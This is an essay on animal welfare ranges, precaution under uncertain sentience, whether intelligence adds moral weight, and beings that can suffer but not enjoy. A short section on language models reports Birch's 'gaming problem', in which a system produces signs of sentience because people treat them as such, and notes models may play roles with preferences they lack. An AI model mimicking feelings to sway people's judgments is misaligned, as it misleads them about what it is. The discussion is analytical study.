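The project uses the human range as its unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer when estimates are averaged. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a hen's worst pain is as bad as a human's and that it is only a hundredth as bad. If the human's pain is the unit, the hen's is on average about half as bad. If the hen's pain is the unit, the human's is on average about 50 times as bad, which would make the hen's about a fiftieth as bad as the human's.

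- With human pain as the unit, a hen's pain is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 on average, so two hens outweigh one human.
- With hen pain as the unit, a human's pain is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 on average, so it takes 51 hens to outweigh one human.

Both calculations use the same beliefs, but their results differ by a factor of about 25. This is called the two envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Similar reasoning seems to show that you should always swap the envelope you are holding for the other one.

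One reply is that people know from experience what human pain is like and are uncertain only about the hen's, so human pain is the fixed quantity and the first calculation is correct. This works if the two possibilities are different facts about hens, but less well if they come from different theories of what makes pain bad. For example, the badness of pain might grow with the number of neurons involved on one theory but not on the other. The theories may also differ on how bad human pain is, so neither species provides a fixed unit, and there is no agreed way to put the theories on a common scale.

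Medians largely avoid the problem. If a hen's range is equally likely to be above or below 0.332 of a human's, then a human's range is equally likely to be above or below about three times a hen's (1/0.332). But someone who wants to prevent the most expected suffering needs the mean. For pigs, the choice hardly matters because Duffy gives a mean of 0.484 and a median of 0.512. For shrimps, the mean is 0.19 and the median is 0.029, so using the mean makes a shrimp count for more than six times as much.

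### How much the decimals mean

Figures with three decimal places can also give a false impression of accuracy. *Reasons to be skeptical* mentions a writer who used the estimates to argue that a charity for shrimps is the most effective in the world. Replying to the essay, Fischer agreed with its list of limitations and said the project had pointed out several from the start. The book's website, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, calls the results tentative and a proof of concept.

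The intervals don't fully solve this problem, even though the one for shrimps runs from almost nothing to more than a human's range. Duffy explains that they reflect uncertainty within the method, such as whether a species has a trait, but not uncertainty about the method itself. If counting traits is the wrong way to measure feeling, the true value could easily lie outside the intervals.

Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders but has more confidence in some broader claims. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and of the pigs, chickens, carp and salmon it studied are within a factor of ten of one another. It is 60% confident that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of these vertebrates' ranges. If a hen's range is at least a tenth of a human's, the project's illustrative fractions imply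 that keeping 40 hens in cages for a year is at least as bad as taking a year of healthy life from a person.

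## Should intelligence raise the level of precaution when sentience is uncertain?

Anyone who decides how to farm shrimps or kill lobsters has to act before scientists know whether these animals feel anything. Intelligence can affect how much protection an animal gets in such cases, because clever behaviour can be evidence of sentience. It is less clear whether people should also take more care with a clever animal than with a dull one that is just as likely to be sentient.

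### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) proposes that we replace the question "Is it sentient?" with the question of whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. A candidate's sentience must be a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and we must have enough evidence to design precautions. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that an all-powerful God would fail this second, practical condition, since we have little idea what would threaten God's welfare.

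An investigation priority does not meet these conditions, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch sorts living things as follows.

| Category | Members |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidates | All adult vertebrates; adult octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; adult crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps; adult insects |
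| Investigation priorities | Penaeid shrimps, insect larvae, spiders, snails and other gastropods, nematode worms |
| Neither | Plants and single-celled organisms |

Fish are candidates largely because of neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that feeling depends on midbrain structures that all vertebrates share. Other scientists think it depends on the cortex. Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he would not give any single theory more than a 50% chance of being correct, but he thinks the midbrain theories describe a realistic possibility, which is enough for candidacy. Adult insects qualify because a brain region called the central complex seems to do a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain. This region is not fully developed in larvae.

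Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that more popular theories link consciousness to connections across the brain rather than to any one region. They also ask why Birch takes midbrain theories seriously but dismisses claims about plants as speculation. Birch concedes that other expert panels could easily reach a different view about insects.

In Birch's framework, it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. He suggests that a panel of citizens should judge whether each proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with responses to other risks. An ant is as much a candidate as an octopus, and intelligence is not a criterion for either candidacy or proportionality.

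### How intelligence helps an animal show its feelings

Birch led a team at the London School of Economics that reviewed the evidence about octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the UK government. The team used eight criteria, most of them about pain. Four concern the animal's nervous system and its response to drugs, such as whether it has receptors for harmful stimuli and whether painkillers change how it reacts to them. The other four concern its behaviour, such as whether it protects a wound, learns new ways to avoid harm, seeks out a painkiller when injured, or weighs a harm against a reward. In one study, goldfish had to risk an electric shock to reach food, and their decisions depended on how strong a shock they expected and how hungry they were.

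A clever animal has more ways to meet criteria for sentience. Birch told 80,000 Hours that an octopus can do much more than a snail to show that it feels, but he does not think this makes a great moral difference. He said that being sentient is enough for a being to matter, and that there is no "VIP tier" for the intelligent. In Proposal 16 of his book, he likewise argues that precautions should depend on markers of sentience, not markers of intelligence or brain size.

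Brain size is a poor guide partly because most neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and seems to add nothing to conscious experience. Animals also don't need many neurons to do complicated things. *Invertebrate sentience*, a review by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, mentions that nematode worms can form long-term memories and that a network of only 12 neurons can perform a simple visual sorting task. But Birch accepts that having very few neurons can be a reason to doubt that a brain could support feeling at all.

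Under Birch's next proposal, an animal can be a sentience candidate without evidence of pain, and planning, working memory and sophisticated learning can count in its favour. Birch treats these signs of intelligence only as evidence, which raises the probability of sentience because some theories connect these abilities with consciousness. The connection is loose. *The edge of sentience in animals*, a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about the book, points out that people do not always experience the contents of their working memory.

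Even a rat's spinal cord that is disconnected from the brain can learn to link stimuli that overlap in time, so Birch's team did not count this kind of learning, such as linking a light with an overlapping shock, as evidence of sentience. It gave more weight to learning when a gap, such as a second, separates the signal from the shock, because there is some evidence that people learn these associations better when they consciously notice the signal.

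Failing a test is also weaker evidence against sentience if the animal would probably fail even if it were sentient. In an invented example, suppose two species each start with a 0.5 probability of sentience, and both fail a test that insentient animals fail 95% of the time. The first species is clever and would fail only 10% of the time if it were sentient, so its probability of sentience drops to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475), or about 0.10. The second species is a poor learner and would fail 80% of the time even if it were sentient, so its probability drops only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.475), or about 0.46. Anyone who treats the second species' failure as being as strong as the first's will underestimate the probability that the second species is sentient.

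People can be in this position too. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors recognised no sign of what she felt and presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, through a keyboard, she reported that she had been frightened and had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

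### The same harm to two animals

Suppose a building project threatens two animals, each of which would lose 10 units of welfare if sentient. The first has rich behaviour that scientists have studied closely, and its probability of sentience is 0.8. The second does little that anyone can interpret, and its probability is 0.4. Multiplying probability by loss gives a weight of 8 for the first animal and 4 for the second.

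Jeff Sebo calls this approach the expected weight view in *The Moral Circle* (2025). He contrasts it with a precautionary view, on which we should treat a possible harm as if it will occur. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who also review this book, say he stays neutral between the two. The table adds a third option, in which the first animal gets a status multiplier of 2 because it is more intelligent.

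| Approach | Rich behaviour (p = 0.8) | Poor behaviour (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the harm will occur | 10 | 10 |
| Expected weight | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Expected weight with a status multiplier | 0.8 × 10 × 2 = 16 | 0.4 × 10 × 1 = 4 |

The multiplier can change what we should do. If the project could spare either one animal of the first kind or three of the second, the expected weights are 8 and 12, so it should spare the three. The multiplier raises the first weight to 16, so the project should spare the one instead.

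Raising the first animal's weight from 8 to 16 needs a separate argument. Its behaviour has already doubled the estimated probability that it is sentient, and therefore its weight. Anyone who doubles the weight again has to explain why the animal's suffering would matter more even if we were certain that both animals felt the same pain. Kagan and McMahan have tried to explain this, with limited success.

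Birch's framework gives no figure for either animal. Both could be candidates for sentience, and people would then compare the available precautions with the risks. It is also unclear whether his framework departs from multiplying probabilities by stakes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that ordinary arithmetic justifies giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, since the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 would be distinctively precautionary, since the expected loss is only 5, and they cannot tell whether Birch would recommend that. They add that Bainbridge's doctors did not need a special principle, because even a small chance that she was suffering outweighed the drawbacks of sedating her.

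The 0.4 might also reflect only a lack of research. Some writers have claimed that sharks and rays lack the nerve cells that detect injury. But Birch cites at least three studies that found one of the two main types, and a 2022 study that was the first to find evidence of the other, in sharks' heads. A probability based on those claims would have been too low because of gaps in the research. Similarly, according to SelfAwarePatterns, Birch could not decide whether spiders are sentience candidates, mostly because there is so little data.

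0.4 can still be the right number to use today, even though research is missing. Perhaps a proper study would be equally likely to raise the second animal's probability to 0.75 or lower it to 0.05, which averages to 0.4. But the study could change the animal's expected weight from 4 to 7.5 or 0.5, which is a good reason to carry it out. Birch would make companies pay for some of this work. If a company wants to farm candidates or investigation priorities that no welfare rules cover yet, he would require it to get a licence, sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, fund the research behind the code.

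### If intelligence might matter

The best argument for giving intelligence extra weight requires only that the hierarchical view might be true. Suppose someone thinks the unitarian view has an 80% chance of being correct, and that there is a 20% chance the first animal should have a multiplier of 2. Her average multiplier for that animal is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, which raises its weight from 8 to 9.6. To leave the weight at 8, she would have to be certain that intelligence doesn't matter in this way. If she protects shrimps because they might feel, it seems inconsistent to ignore the chance that intelligence matters.

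This is a good argument, but it supports a much smaller increase than the multiplier would. The size of the increase also depends on an arbitrary choice. The same hierarchical view could give the clever animal a multiplier of 1 and the dull one a multiplier of 0.5. The weights would then be 8 and 0.4 × 10 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 3.6, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 for the earlier weights of 9.6 and 4. This is another version of the two envelopes problem, and there is no agreed way to choose between the two calculations.

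Anyone who counts all the ways intelligence might add weight should also count the ways it might reduce it. Akhtar suggested that pain may be worse for a being that cannot tell itself the pain will end. If there is a 20% chance that the dull animal would lose twice as much from the injury, its weight rises from 4 to 4.8, and the ratio between 9.6 and 4.8 is 2 to 1 again.

Sebo also takes seriously the possibility that agency is enough for moral status without sentience. This makes little difference for animals with rich behaviour. If there is a 10% chance that agency is enough, the first animal's probability of mattering rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. But for a machine with agency and only a 1% chance of sentience, the probability would rise from 0.01 to about 0.11. Nearly all of the machine's claim to protection would come from doubt about moral theory rather than evidence that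 it feels.

Tiny probabilities of sentience cause more trouble. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that microbes are sentient, and that each would have a millionth of a human's capacity for welfare. More than a million billion microbes would then outweigh one person. Sebo calls this sort of problem "Pascal's bugging". He writes that he should not devote his life to caring for the microbes in his own body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his basis for this unclear.

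The argument for intelligence can go wrong in the same way. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a highly intelligent machine has a billion times a person's moral status, that chance alone adds 1,000 to its average multiplier. A theory that almost nobody believes would then make the machine's interests outweigh those of a thousand people.

One response is to ignore any possibility that has no positive evidence for it. Birch imagines someone who says antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays. Nobody can prove that bacteria feel nothing, but this person has given no reason to prefer Wednesdays. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise think a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will occur.

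A cut-off that excluded every species with less than a 1% chance of sentience would let people ignore 10,000 species with a 0.1% chance each, even though about ten of them would probably be sentient. But any sensible cut-off would remove the billionfold multiplier and keep the modest one. Serious philosophers defend the hierarchical view with arguments that give some reason to believe it. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of being true therefore has a reason to protect the cleverer animal slightly more, unless she thinks simpler animals are just as likely to lose more from the same injury.

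### Insects and thinking machines

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong set out two arguments that would greatly reduce the priority people give to humans. Each combines a moral principle with a scientific claim, and they think many people could accept either pair.

The first argument, about insects, combines a moral principle with a scientific claim. The principle is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for good and bad experiences. The claim is that many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they would count for as much as 10^19 ÷ 10^6 = 10^13 humans, over a thousand times the number of people alive. Even if there were a 10% chance that insects have this capacity, their expected moral weight would be more than a hundred times humanity's.

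The second argument is about machines. Its moral principle is that a being whose capacity for conscious practical deliberation equals or exceeds a human's deserves at least the same rights as humans. Its scientific claim is that AI systems will soon have this capacity. If many such systems existed and their desires conflicted with those of humans, they could have a strong claim to get their way.

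It is hard to escape both arguments by appealing to intelligence. If humans outweigh insects because human minds are more sophisticated, a machine with a still more sophisticated mind could outweigh humans for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that humans are just above the threshold that lifts them over every other animal, while denying that there could be a higher threshold.

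This version of the second argument doesn't apply to a unitarian, because she never gave humans extra weight for being intelligent. The first argument still applies unless she denies that tiny amounts of welfare in vast numbers of insects can together outweigh the welfare of people. Sebo accepts that they could in principle. He says that if ants would experience more pleasure in total than humans, we should choose the ants, all else being equal, and he calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". He adds that in practice it might be difficult to ensure that insects' lives are good overall, since so many die very young.

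The scientific claim about machines is also a strong one, because it requires conscious deliberation, and evidence that a machine reasons well does not show that it is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong endorse neither conclusion, and they disagree about how to respond. One is tempted to accept that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change any moral principle that implies this.

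### Being cautious on whose behalf

Birch thinks it is worse to treat a sentient being as if it feels nothing than to treat an insentient being as sentient. The first mistake tends to do the being terrible harm. The second may waste time and money, but the harm is often less serious and easier to control.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that an appeal to caution does not settle which error to avoid. We should restrict fishing that might hurt fish if we most want to avoid hurting them, but allow it until the evidence of pain is stronger if we most want to avoid harming the people who catch, sell and eat fish. They also describe a cautious policy, based on John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty, that would restrict what people do only if there is enough reason to believe that it harms another sentient creature. This policy puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict fishing,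 whereas Birch puts it on people who want to fish.

Birch's argument works well when the precaution takes little effort. A restaurant that stuns lobsters before boiling them wastes only that effort if lobsters feel nothing, whereas boiling them without stunning means many die in agony if they can feel.

The argument is much less helpful when both mistakes are terrible. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will kill either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. On their figures for insects, with a 10% chance that each has a millionth of a human's sentience, the colony counts for 10^7 × 0.1 × 10^−6 = 1 human. The colony would outweigh the neighbour if the probability were five times higher, and would count for less if it were five times lower. Advice to be cautious doesn't help anyone decide which probability to use.

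Birch leaves such decisions to citizens' panels, which would almost certainly save the neighbour. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect panels to protect established human interests even when Birch's principles favour the opposite decision. They object that nothing in those principles explains why humans should have all the votes. They calculate that if species had seats in proportion to their numbers, their likelihood of sentience and their degree of sentience, insects would have about a hundred seats for every human one, though they do not mean this as a practical plan.

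### Language models

Language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can do things that would be impressive evidence of feeling in an animal. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, mentions a study in which models made trade-offs involving states that the researchers stipulated to be painful or pleasurable. In another study, models could leave a conversation, and they showed patterns in which kinds they left. A third found "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the researchers distinguished these from felt emotions.

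McClelland asks how we could rule out that a model has no good or bad states and has only learned from its training data to respond as if it did. It might also be playing the part of someone with preferences it doesn't have. Birch calls a related difficulty the "gaming problem". If a system or its designers learn which behaviours people treat as signs of sentience, the system may produce them for that reason. He would discount any sign that may have arisen this way.

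The same behaviour can be stronger evidence of sentience in one case than in another. Like the language models in the trade-off study, hermit crabs make trade-offs, tolerating different levels of electric shock depending on the quality of their shell. But a language model has learned from text in which people constantly try to avoid pain, so it would probably make similar choices whether or not it felt anything. Its choices should therefore hardly change our estimate of the probability that it is sentient. The crabs' behaviour is better evidence, because they have not learned from such text, but it is not proof. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and may do so without experiencing anything.

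Greater skill at imitating people makes this problem worse, because a system can then show more signs of feelings it doesn't have. Birch therefore suggests looking at how a system works internally. According to one theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its parts at once, through a "global workspace". If an AI system had developed such a workspace without anyone designing it, Birch would treat the system as a candidate for sentience. He also thinks that a computer emulation of an animal's brain might be sentient without being very intelligent, so he would not let intelligence set the level of precaution for machines either.

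McClelland doubts that precautions for machines can work as Birch intends. If precautions begin once sentience is likely enough, someone has to estimate that likelihood, and estimates for machines have a very large margin of error. For example, if precautions began at a 5% chance and an estimate ran from 1% to 50%, nobody could say whether the machine qualified. Another approach is to avoid building any AI system that might be conscious. But people also disagree about which systems might be conscious, and some are confident that current language models are not.

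McClelland proposes asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks see colours. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they do not experience colour even without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, a machine with no states that would feel good or bad could not be sentient, even if it were conscious. He thinks engineers should avoid building machines that do have such states. If advanced AI needed them, avoiding them would mean giving up its benefits, but he thinks the burden is on critics to show that it does need them.

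This is a sensible way to avoid creating machines that suffer, but it may be harder to apply than McClelland hopes. Language models learn to imitate people and play roles, which makes it difficult to tell whether they have good or bad states, as well as whether they are conscious. He also assumes that only sentient beings matter, so his policy would not protect machines that resembled Chalmers's Vulcans.

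### Octopuses, primates and elephants in law

Laws on animals use both sentience and intelligence, often without separating them. In 1992 the UK government asked an advisory committee whether its law on animal experiments should cover octopuses and their relatives. The committee could not be certain that these animals feel pain, but it gave one species, the common octopus, the benefit of the doubt, citing its "large neurological mass" and complex behaviour. Birch thinks it was right to protect the octopus but that the size of its nervous system was a dubious reason. It was also odd to protect only one of about 300 octopus species.

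In 2010 the European Union extended its rules on animal experiments to all cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Its expert panel had also recommended including decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. The EU left them out after bioscience industry representatives argued that including them would create too much paperwork. Birch replies that excessive paperwork is a reason to simplify the procedures for all protected animals.

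The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires the government to pay "all due regard" to the welfare of sentient animals when it makes policy, and it set up a committee to check that this happens. The first draft covered only vertebrates, but the final Act also covers cephalopods and decapods, following the review by Birch's team. Crabs, which are decapods, are not known for their intelligence, so their inclusion fits Proposal 16 well. Mind Matters' *Edge of Sentience Summarizes Research on Animals’, AIs’ Feelings* (2025) quotes Birch as saying that a new California law against octopus farming also cites the team's work. He worries that attention to octopuses will make people forget about insects, which companies are beginning to farm.

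The EU's 2010 directive allows experiments on monkeys only under stricter conditions than for most animals, and it bans experiments on great apes except in rare emergencies. It cites primates' genetic closeness to humans and their highly developed social skills, which make their needs hard to meet in a laboratory. A unitarian can accept the point about needs, because a monkey that needs company will suffer more if caged alone. Genetic closeness to humans, however, does not measure intelligence or feeling.

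Lawyers for apes and elephants have relied more directly on intelligence. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation, has asked courts to free individual animals through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. It argues that these animals are autonomous, or able to choose how to live, and so have a right to liberty. In 2014 a New York appeals court rejected a petition for a chimpanzee called Tommy, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, although newborn babies have legal rights without being able to bear such duties.

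In 2022 New York's highest court ruled by five votes to two against Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had recognised herself in a mirror. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that habeas corpus is for human beings. Colorado's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, ruling unanimously against five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. But in 2016 a court in Argentina had granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a zoo in Mendoza, and she moved to a sanctuary in Brazil.

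The American judges decided that the capacity to feel or think does not make an animal a legal person. They did not deny that the animals had these capacities. Even if an argument from autonomy succeeded, it would do little for most animals, because a hen might suffer badly in a cage without being able to choose how to live as an elephant can. But autonomy is relevant to what an elephant loses in a zoo. If it wants to roam long distances and decide where to go, confinement frustrates more of what it wants, and this is a reason to free it even if its suffering counts no more than a hen's.

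## What is owed to a being that can suffer but cannot enjoy?

A suffering-only being can have bad experiences but no good ones, so its best hours are those without suffering. Some duties depend on a being's capacity for pain and others on its capacity for pleasure, which is easy to miss because writers on animals usually mention pain and pleasure together.

### Could there be such a being?

The idea of a being that can suffer but cannot enjoy is coherent. Such a being needs a neutral state to return to when its suffering stops, and standard scientific models of affect include one. Its behavior could also look ordinary. An animal might eat only because hunger is unpleasant and seek the sun only because cold is unpleasant, and an observer would think it liked food and warmth.

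When a toothache stops, most people feel something good. If relief is itself a pleasure, any being whose suffering ever ends has at least one good experience. *A rift between implicit and explicit conditioned valence* (Andreatta, Mühlberger and colleagues, 2010) notes that fruit flies avoid an odour that came before a painful event but approach one that came after it. In the paper's human experiments, signals that had followed pain weakened the startle reflex, which suggests a positive response, but the same people rated those signals as emotionally negative.

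*Independent natural genetic variation of punishment- versus relief-memory* (Appel, Scholz and colleagues, 2016) compared how well different strains of fruit fly remembered odours linked with punishment and odours linked with relief. Strains that were good at one were not reliably good at the other, so evolution could perhaps weaken one kind of memory without affecting the other. However, the study measured memory, and nobody knows whether a fly feels pain or relief. Even if relief felt like nothing, a being that went from agony to a neutral state would still be better off. The examples below assume that relief can raise a suffering-only being no higher than neutral.

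### Jo Cameron and anhedonia

Jo Cameron, the Scottish woman whom Chalmers compares to half a Vulcan, has roughly the opposite condition. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she took nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful afterwards. She had often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Her doctors found her happy and optimistic. An unusual combination of genetic variants seems to slow her breakdown of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more of it than the blood of the people she was compared with.

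Cameron's case suggests that good feelings can survive when most bad ones are missing. It does not show that the reverse is possible, because pain might still depend on the brain's systems for pleasure. Cameron has presumably had some bad experiences too, since a dose of morphine once gave her severe nausea and vomiting for two days.

Severe anhedonia looks closer to the condition of a suffering-only being, since psychiatrists have traditionally defined it as a loss of pleasure and many people who have it are in great distress. But some of them may enjoy things more than the definition implies. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 patients with major depression and 51 healthy people to rate snacks before and after the food was in front of them. The patients initially wanted the snacks less, by about five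 points on a 100-point scale, but that difference disappeared once the food arrived. The researchers found no difference at any stage in how much the two groups liked the snacks. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* similarly reports that many patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease attach little value to any pleasure in their lives but rate the taste of ice cream normally, which suggests that they have lost the desire for pleasures more than the ability to enjoy them.

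However, *Diminished Anticipatory and Consummatory Pleasure in Dysphoria*, a study that sampled people's experiences, found that people with low mood both expected less pleasure and felt less of it at the time. A patient might enjoy a biscuit but get no pleasure from her friends or her work. Even someone who felt no pleasure for months would not clearly be a suffering-only being, because she might recover.

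Anhedonia is more useful as a moral test. Suppose a woman who currently enjoys nothing goes to the dentist with an abscess. No decent dentist would give her less anaesthetic because she lacks pleasure. The abscess would be just as urgent if her anhedonia were incurable, so the dentist does not need to know her prognosis, and her pain does not matter only because she may one day recover.

### Do invertebrates have good feelings?

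Invertebrates can seem able to suffer but not to enjoy because scientists have searched harder for their pain than for their pleasure. A crab could meet many of the criteria Birch's team used even if no one had asked whether it enjoys anything.

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave bumblebees a clear path from their nest to a feeding area, with loose wooden balls on one side and fixed balls on the other. Bees left the path to roll the loose balls, although this brought them no food. Young bees rolled more balls than older ones, just as young vertebrates tend to play more than adults. In another experiment, bees found loose balls in a chamber of one colour but not in a chamber of another. They later preferred the colour of the chamber with balls, which suggests that they found rolling rewarding in itself.

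Other experiments test for something like optimism. In *Shared feelings?*, Mendl (2026) describes how Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues taught bees that flowers of one colour held sugar water and flowers of another held plain water. Bees that then got an unexpected drop of sugar water went to flowers of an in-between colour sooner than other bees did, as if they expected more from them. The sugar might have made them livelier, but the researchers got a similar result in a maze where bees had to choose left or right, and extra energy would not favour either side. Bees also became more "optimistic" after half a minute with a bee that had just had sugar, though not if they met in the dark. By contrast, *Physically stressed bees expect less reward* reports that shaking or trapping bees made them less likely to choose the place they associated with a large reward.

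These bees' choices may reflect a change in how they generalise from one colour to another, rather than a good or bad mood. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, tested a wider range of colours. Bees given a treat visited the in-between colours more often, but visited colours on the far side of the rewarded one less often. If the treat had simply made them hopeful, we would not expect them to visit those colours less. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, cite recent work that compared several explanations and still favoured an emotion-like bias.

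*Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives* (Barron, 2026) describes the newest evidence, from a study in which Barron took part. After drinking a drop of sugar water, bees kept extending and retracting their tongues in the air, like someone smacking their lips. After dilute salt water, they shook their heads and wiped their tongues. But when the researchers dehydrated the bees by warming them, they drank the salt water and made the movements they usually made after sugar. The response therefore depended on what the bee needed and was not a fixed reaction to a chemical.

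According to Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026), dopamine and octopamine made the bees keener to feed but did not affect these tongue movements. Anandamide, which Cameron has in unusual amounts, increased the movements. Wanting and liking may therefore have separate chemistry in bees, as they seem to in mammals.

Barron says the study does not prove that bees feel emotions. The evidence that insects suffer is open to similar doubts. Chittka and colleagues mention that even headless cockroaches stop trying to avoid shocks after repeatedly receiving ones they could not escape, so behaviour that looks like despair can occur without a brain. If bees feel anything, the evidence gives no good reason to think they feel only bad things. A shortage of evidence that crabs and shrimps feel pleasure may only mean that few people have looked for it.

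### Does Singer require both capacities?

*What is sentience?* separates the question of whether sentient beings count morally at all from what follows if they do. In a well-known sentence from *Animal Liberation*, which Chalmers quotes, Singer says that "the capacity for suffering and enjoying things" is a prerequisite for having interests. Read strictly, the "and" implies that a being with only one of these capacities has no interests, which seems to exclude beings that can suffer but not enjoy from counting morally at all.

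Singer probably meant to include beings that can suffer but cannot enjoy. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, quotes a passage from *Practical Ethics* in which Singer uses sentience as shorthand for the capacity "to suffer or experience enjoyment or happiness". DeGrazia, in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, also uses "or", attributing interests to beings that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

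Singer's reasons matter more than his use of "and". He argues that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer, and this applies equally to a mouse that never enjoys its food. Someone could defend requiring both capacities by claiming that nothing can be bad for a being unless something can also be good for it. But moving from pain to a neutral state improves the condition of a being that can only suffer, so things can be good for it in that sense without pleasure.

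### Relief and the capacity for pleasure

Others therefore have the same reason to relieve a suffering-only being as to relieve anyone else in equal pain. But it has no claim to pleasures it cannot have, so some of the usual duties do not apply. A farmer might give pigs straw to root in partly because they enjoy it. He would not have that reason with a suffering-only pig, though he should still give it straw if boredom would distress it.

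A being that can suffer but cannot enjoy might have a claim to be given the capacity for enjoyment. Chappell (2020), in *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status*, makes a similar argument about Vulcans. He is inclined to think that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad in itself for the Vulcan, so its welfare stays at zero. But if we could give it feelings, we would have a strong reason to do so for the Vulcan's sake, because it could look forward to a better future. He contrasts this with making a zombie conscious. We might have some reason to bring a new good life into the world, but we would not be helping anyone who existed before the change.

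The argument is even stronger for a being that can suffer but not enjoy, because a being in pain clearly has welfare, while someone might doubt that a Vulcan does. The suffering being would gain a great deal from a safe treatment that let it enjoy warmth, food and company.

One objection is that if we should give a suffering-only pig the capacity for pleasure, perhaps we should also give an ordinary pig the capacity to enjoy music, and so on without limit. Chappell's argument implies some reason to give the ordinary pig this capacity if it would benefit. But the reason is weaker if the pig already has good things in its life, and the drawbacks and risks of the change could easily outweigh it. The same individual must also still exist after the change to benefit from it. A treatment that replaced everything in a being's mind would be more like exchanging the being for a happier one.

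### Ending such a life

According to hedonism, a painless death takes nothing good from a suffering-only being, because it has no good experiences ahead of it. If it would otherwise suffer again, death is a benefit. Many people believe this about a dog with an incurable and agonising cancer. But hedonism also implies it about a suffering-only being whose only trouble is an occasional itch. Because the being has no pleasure to outweigh the itch, even one more itch makes its future worse than no future. This conclusion is easier to accept about a very simple animal than about a creature with plans.

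On other theories of welfare, a being that can suffer but not enjoy may lose more by dying. Suppose a woman like this wants to finish a history of her town. If getting what one wants is good even when it brings no pleasure, dying halfway through the book may be a loss for her. But many desires give her no reason to stay alive. Her wish to be less cold is a reason to put on a coat, but death would end the cold too. Only a desire for something she has to live to achieve, or a desire to live for its own sake, counts against dying.

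An objective-list theorist could add that knowledge and friendship make her life better even though she never enjoys them. Smithies would disagree, because someone who cannot enjoy anything may never feel drawn to anything. But if Chalmers is right that Vulcans can have good reasons to pursue what they judge important, then she can have such reasons too.

In practice, we should be very reluctant to kill an animal on the grounds that it has no pleasures to lose. Suppose a crab suffers 5 units a day, and there is a 20% chance that it also has pleasures worth 30 units a day. The expected value of each day is then 0.2 × 30 − 5 = 1, so killing the crab painlessly 100 days early would deprive it of 100 units on average. Someone who assumed it had no pleasures would conclude that the same death spared it 500 units of suffering. The calculation counts suffering and pleasure equally, which is open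 to dispute, but it shows that whether death harms an animal can depend on its capacity for pleasure, which few people have looked for.

### Creating one

On hedonism, the life of a suffering-only being is bad for it overall if it suffers at all, and at best neutral if it never does. People who breed animals sometimes say that the animals benefit from having lives worth living, but this cannot be true of a suffering-only being, and nobody misses out if it is never born.

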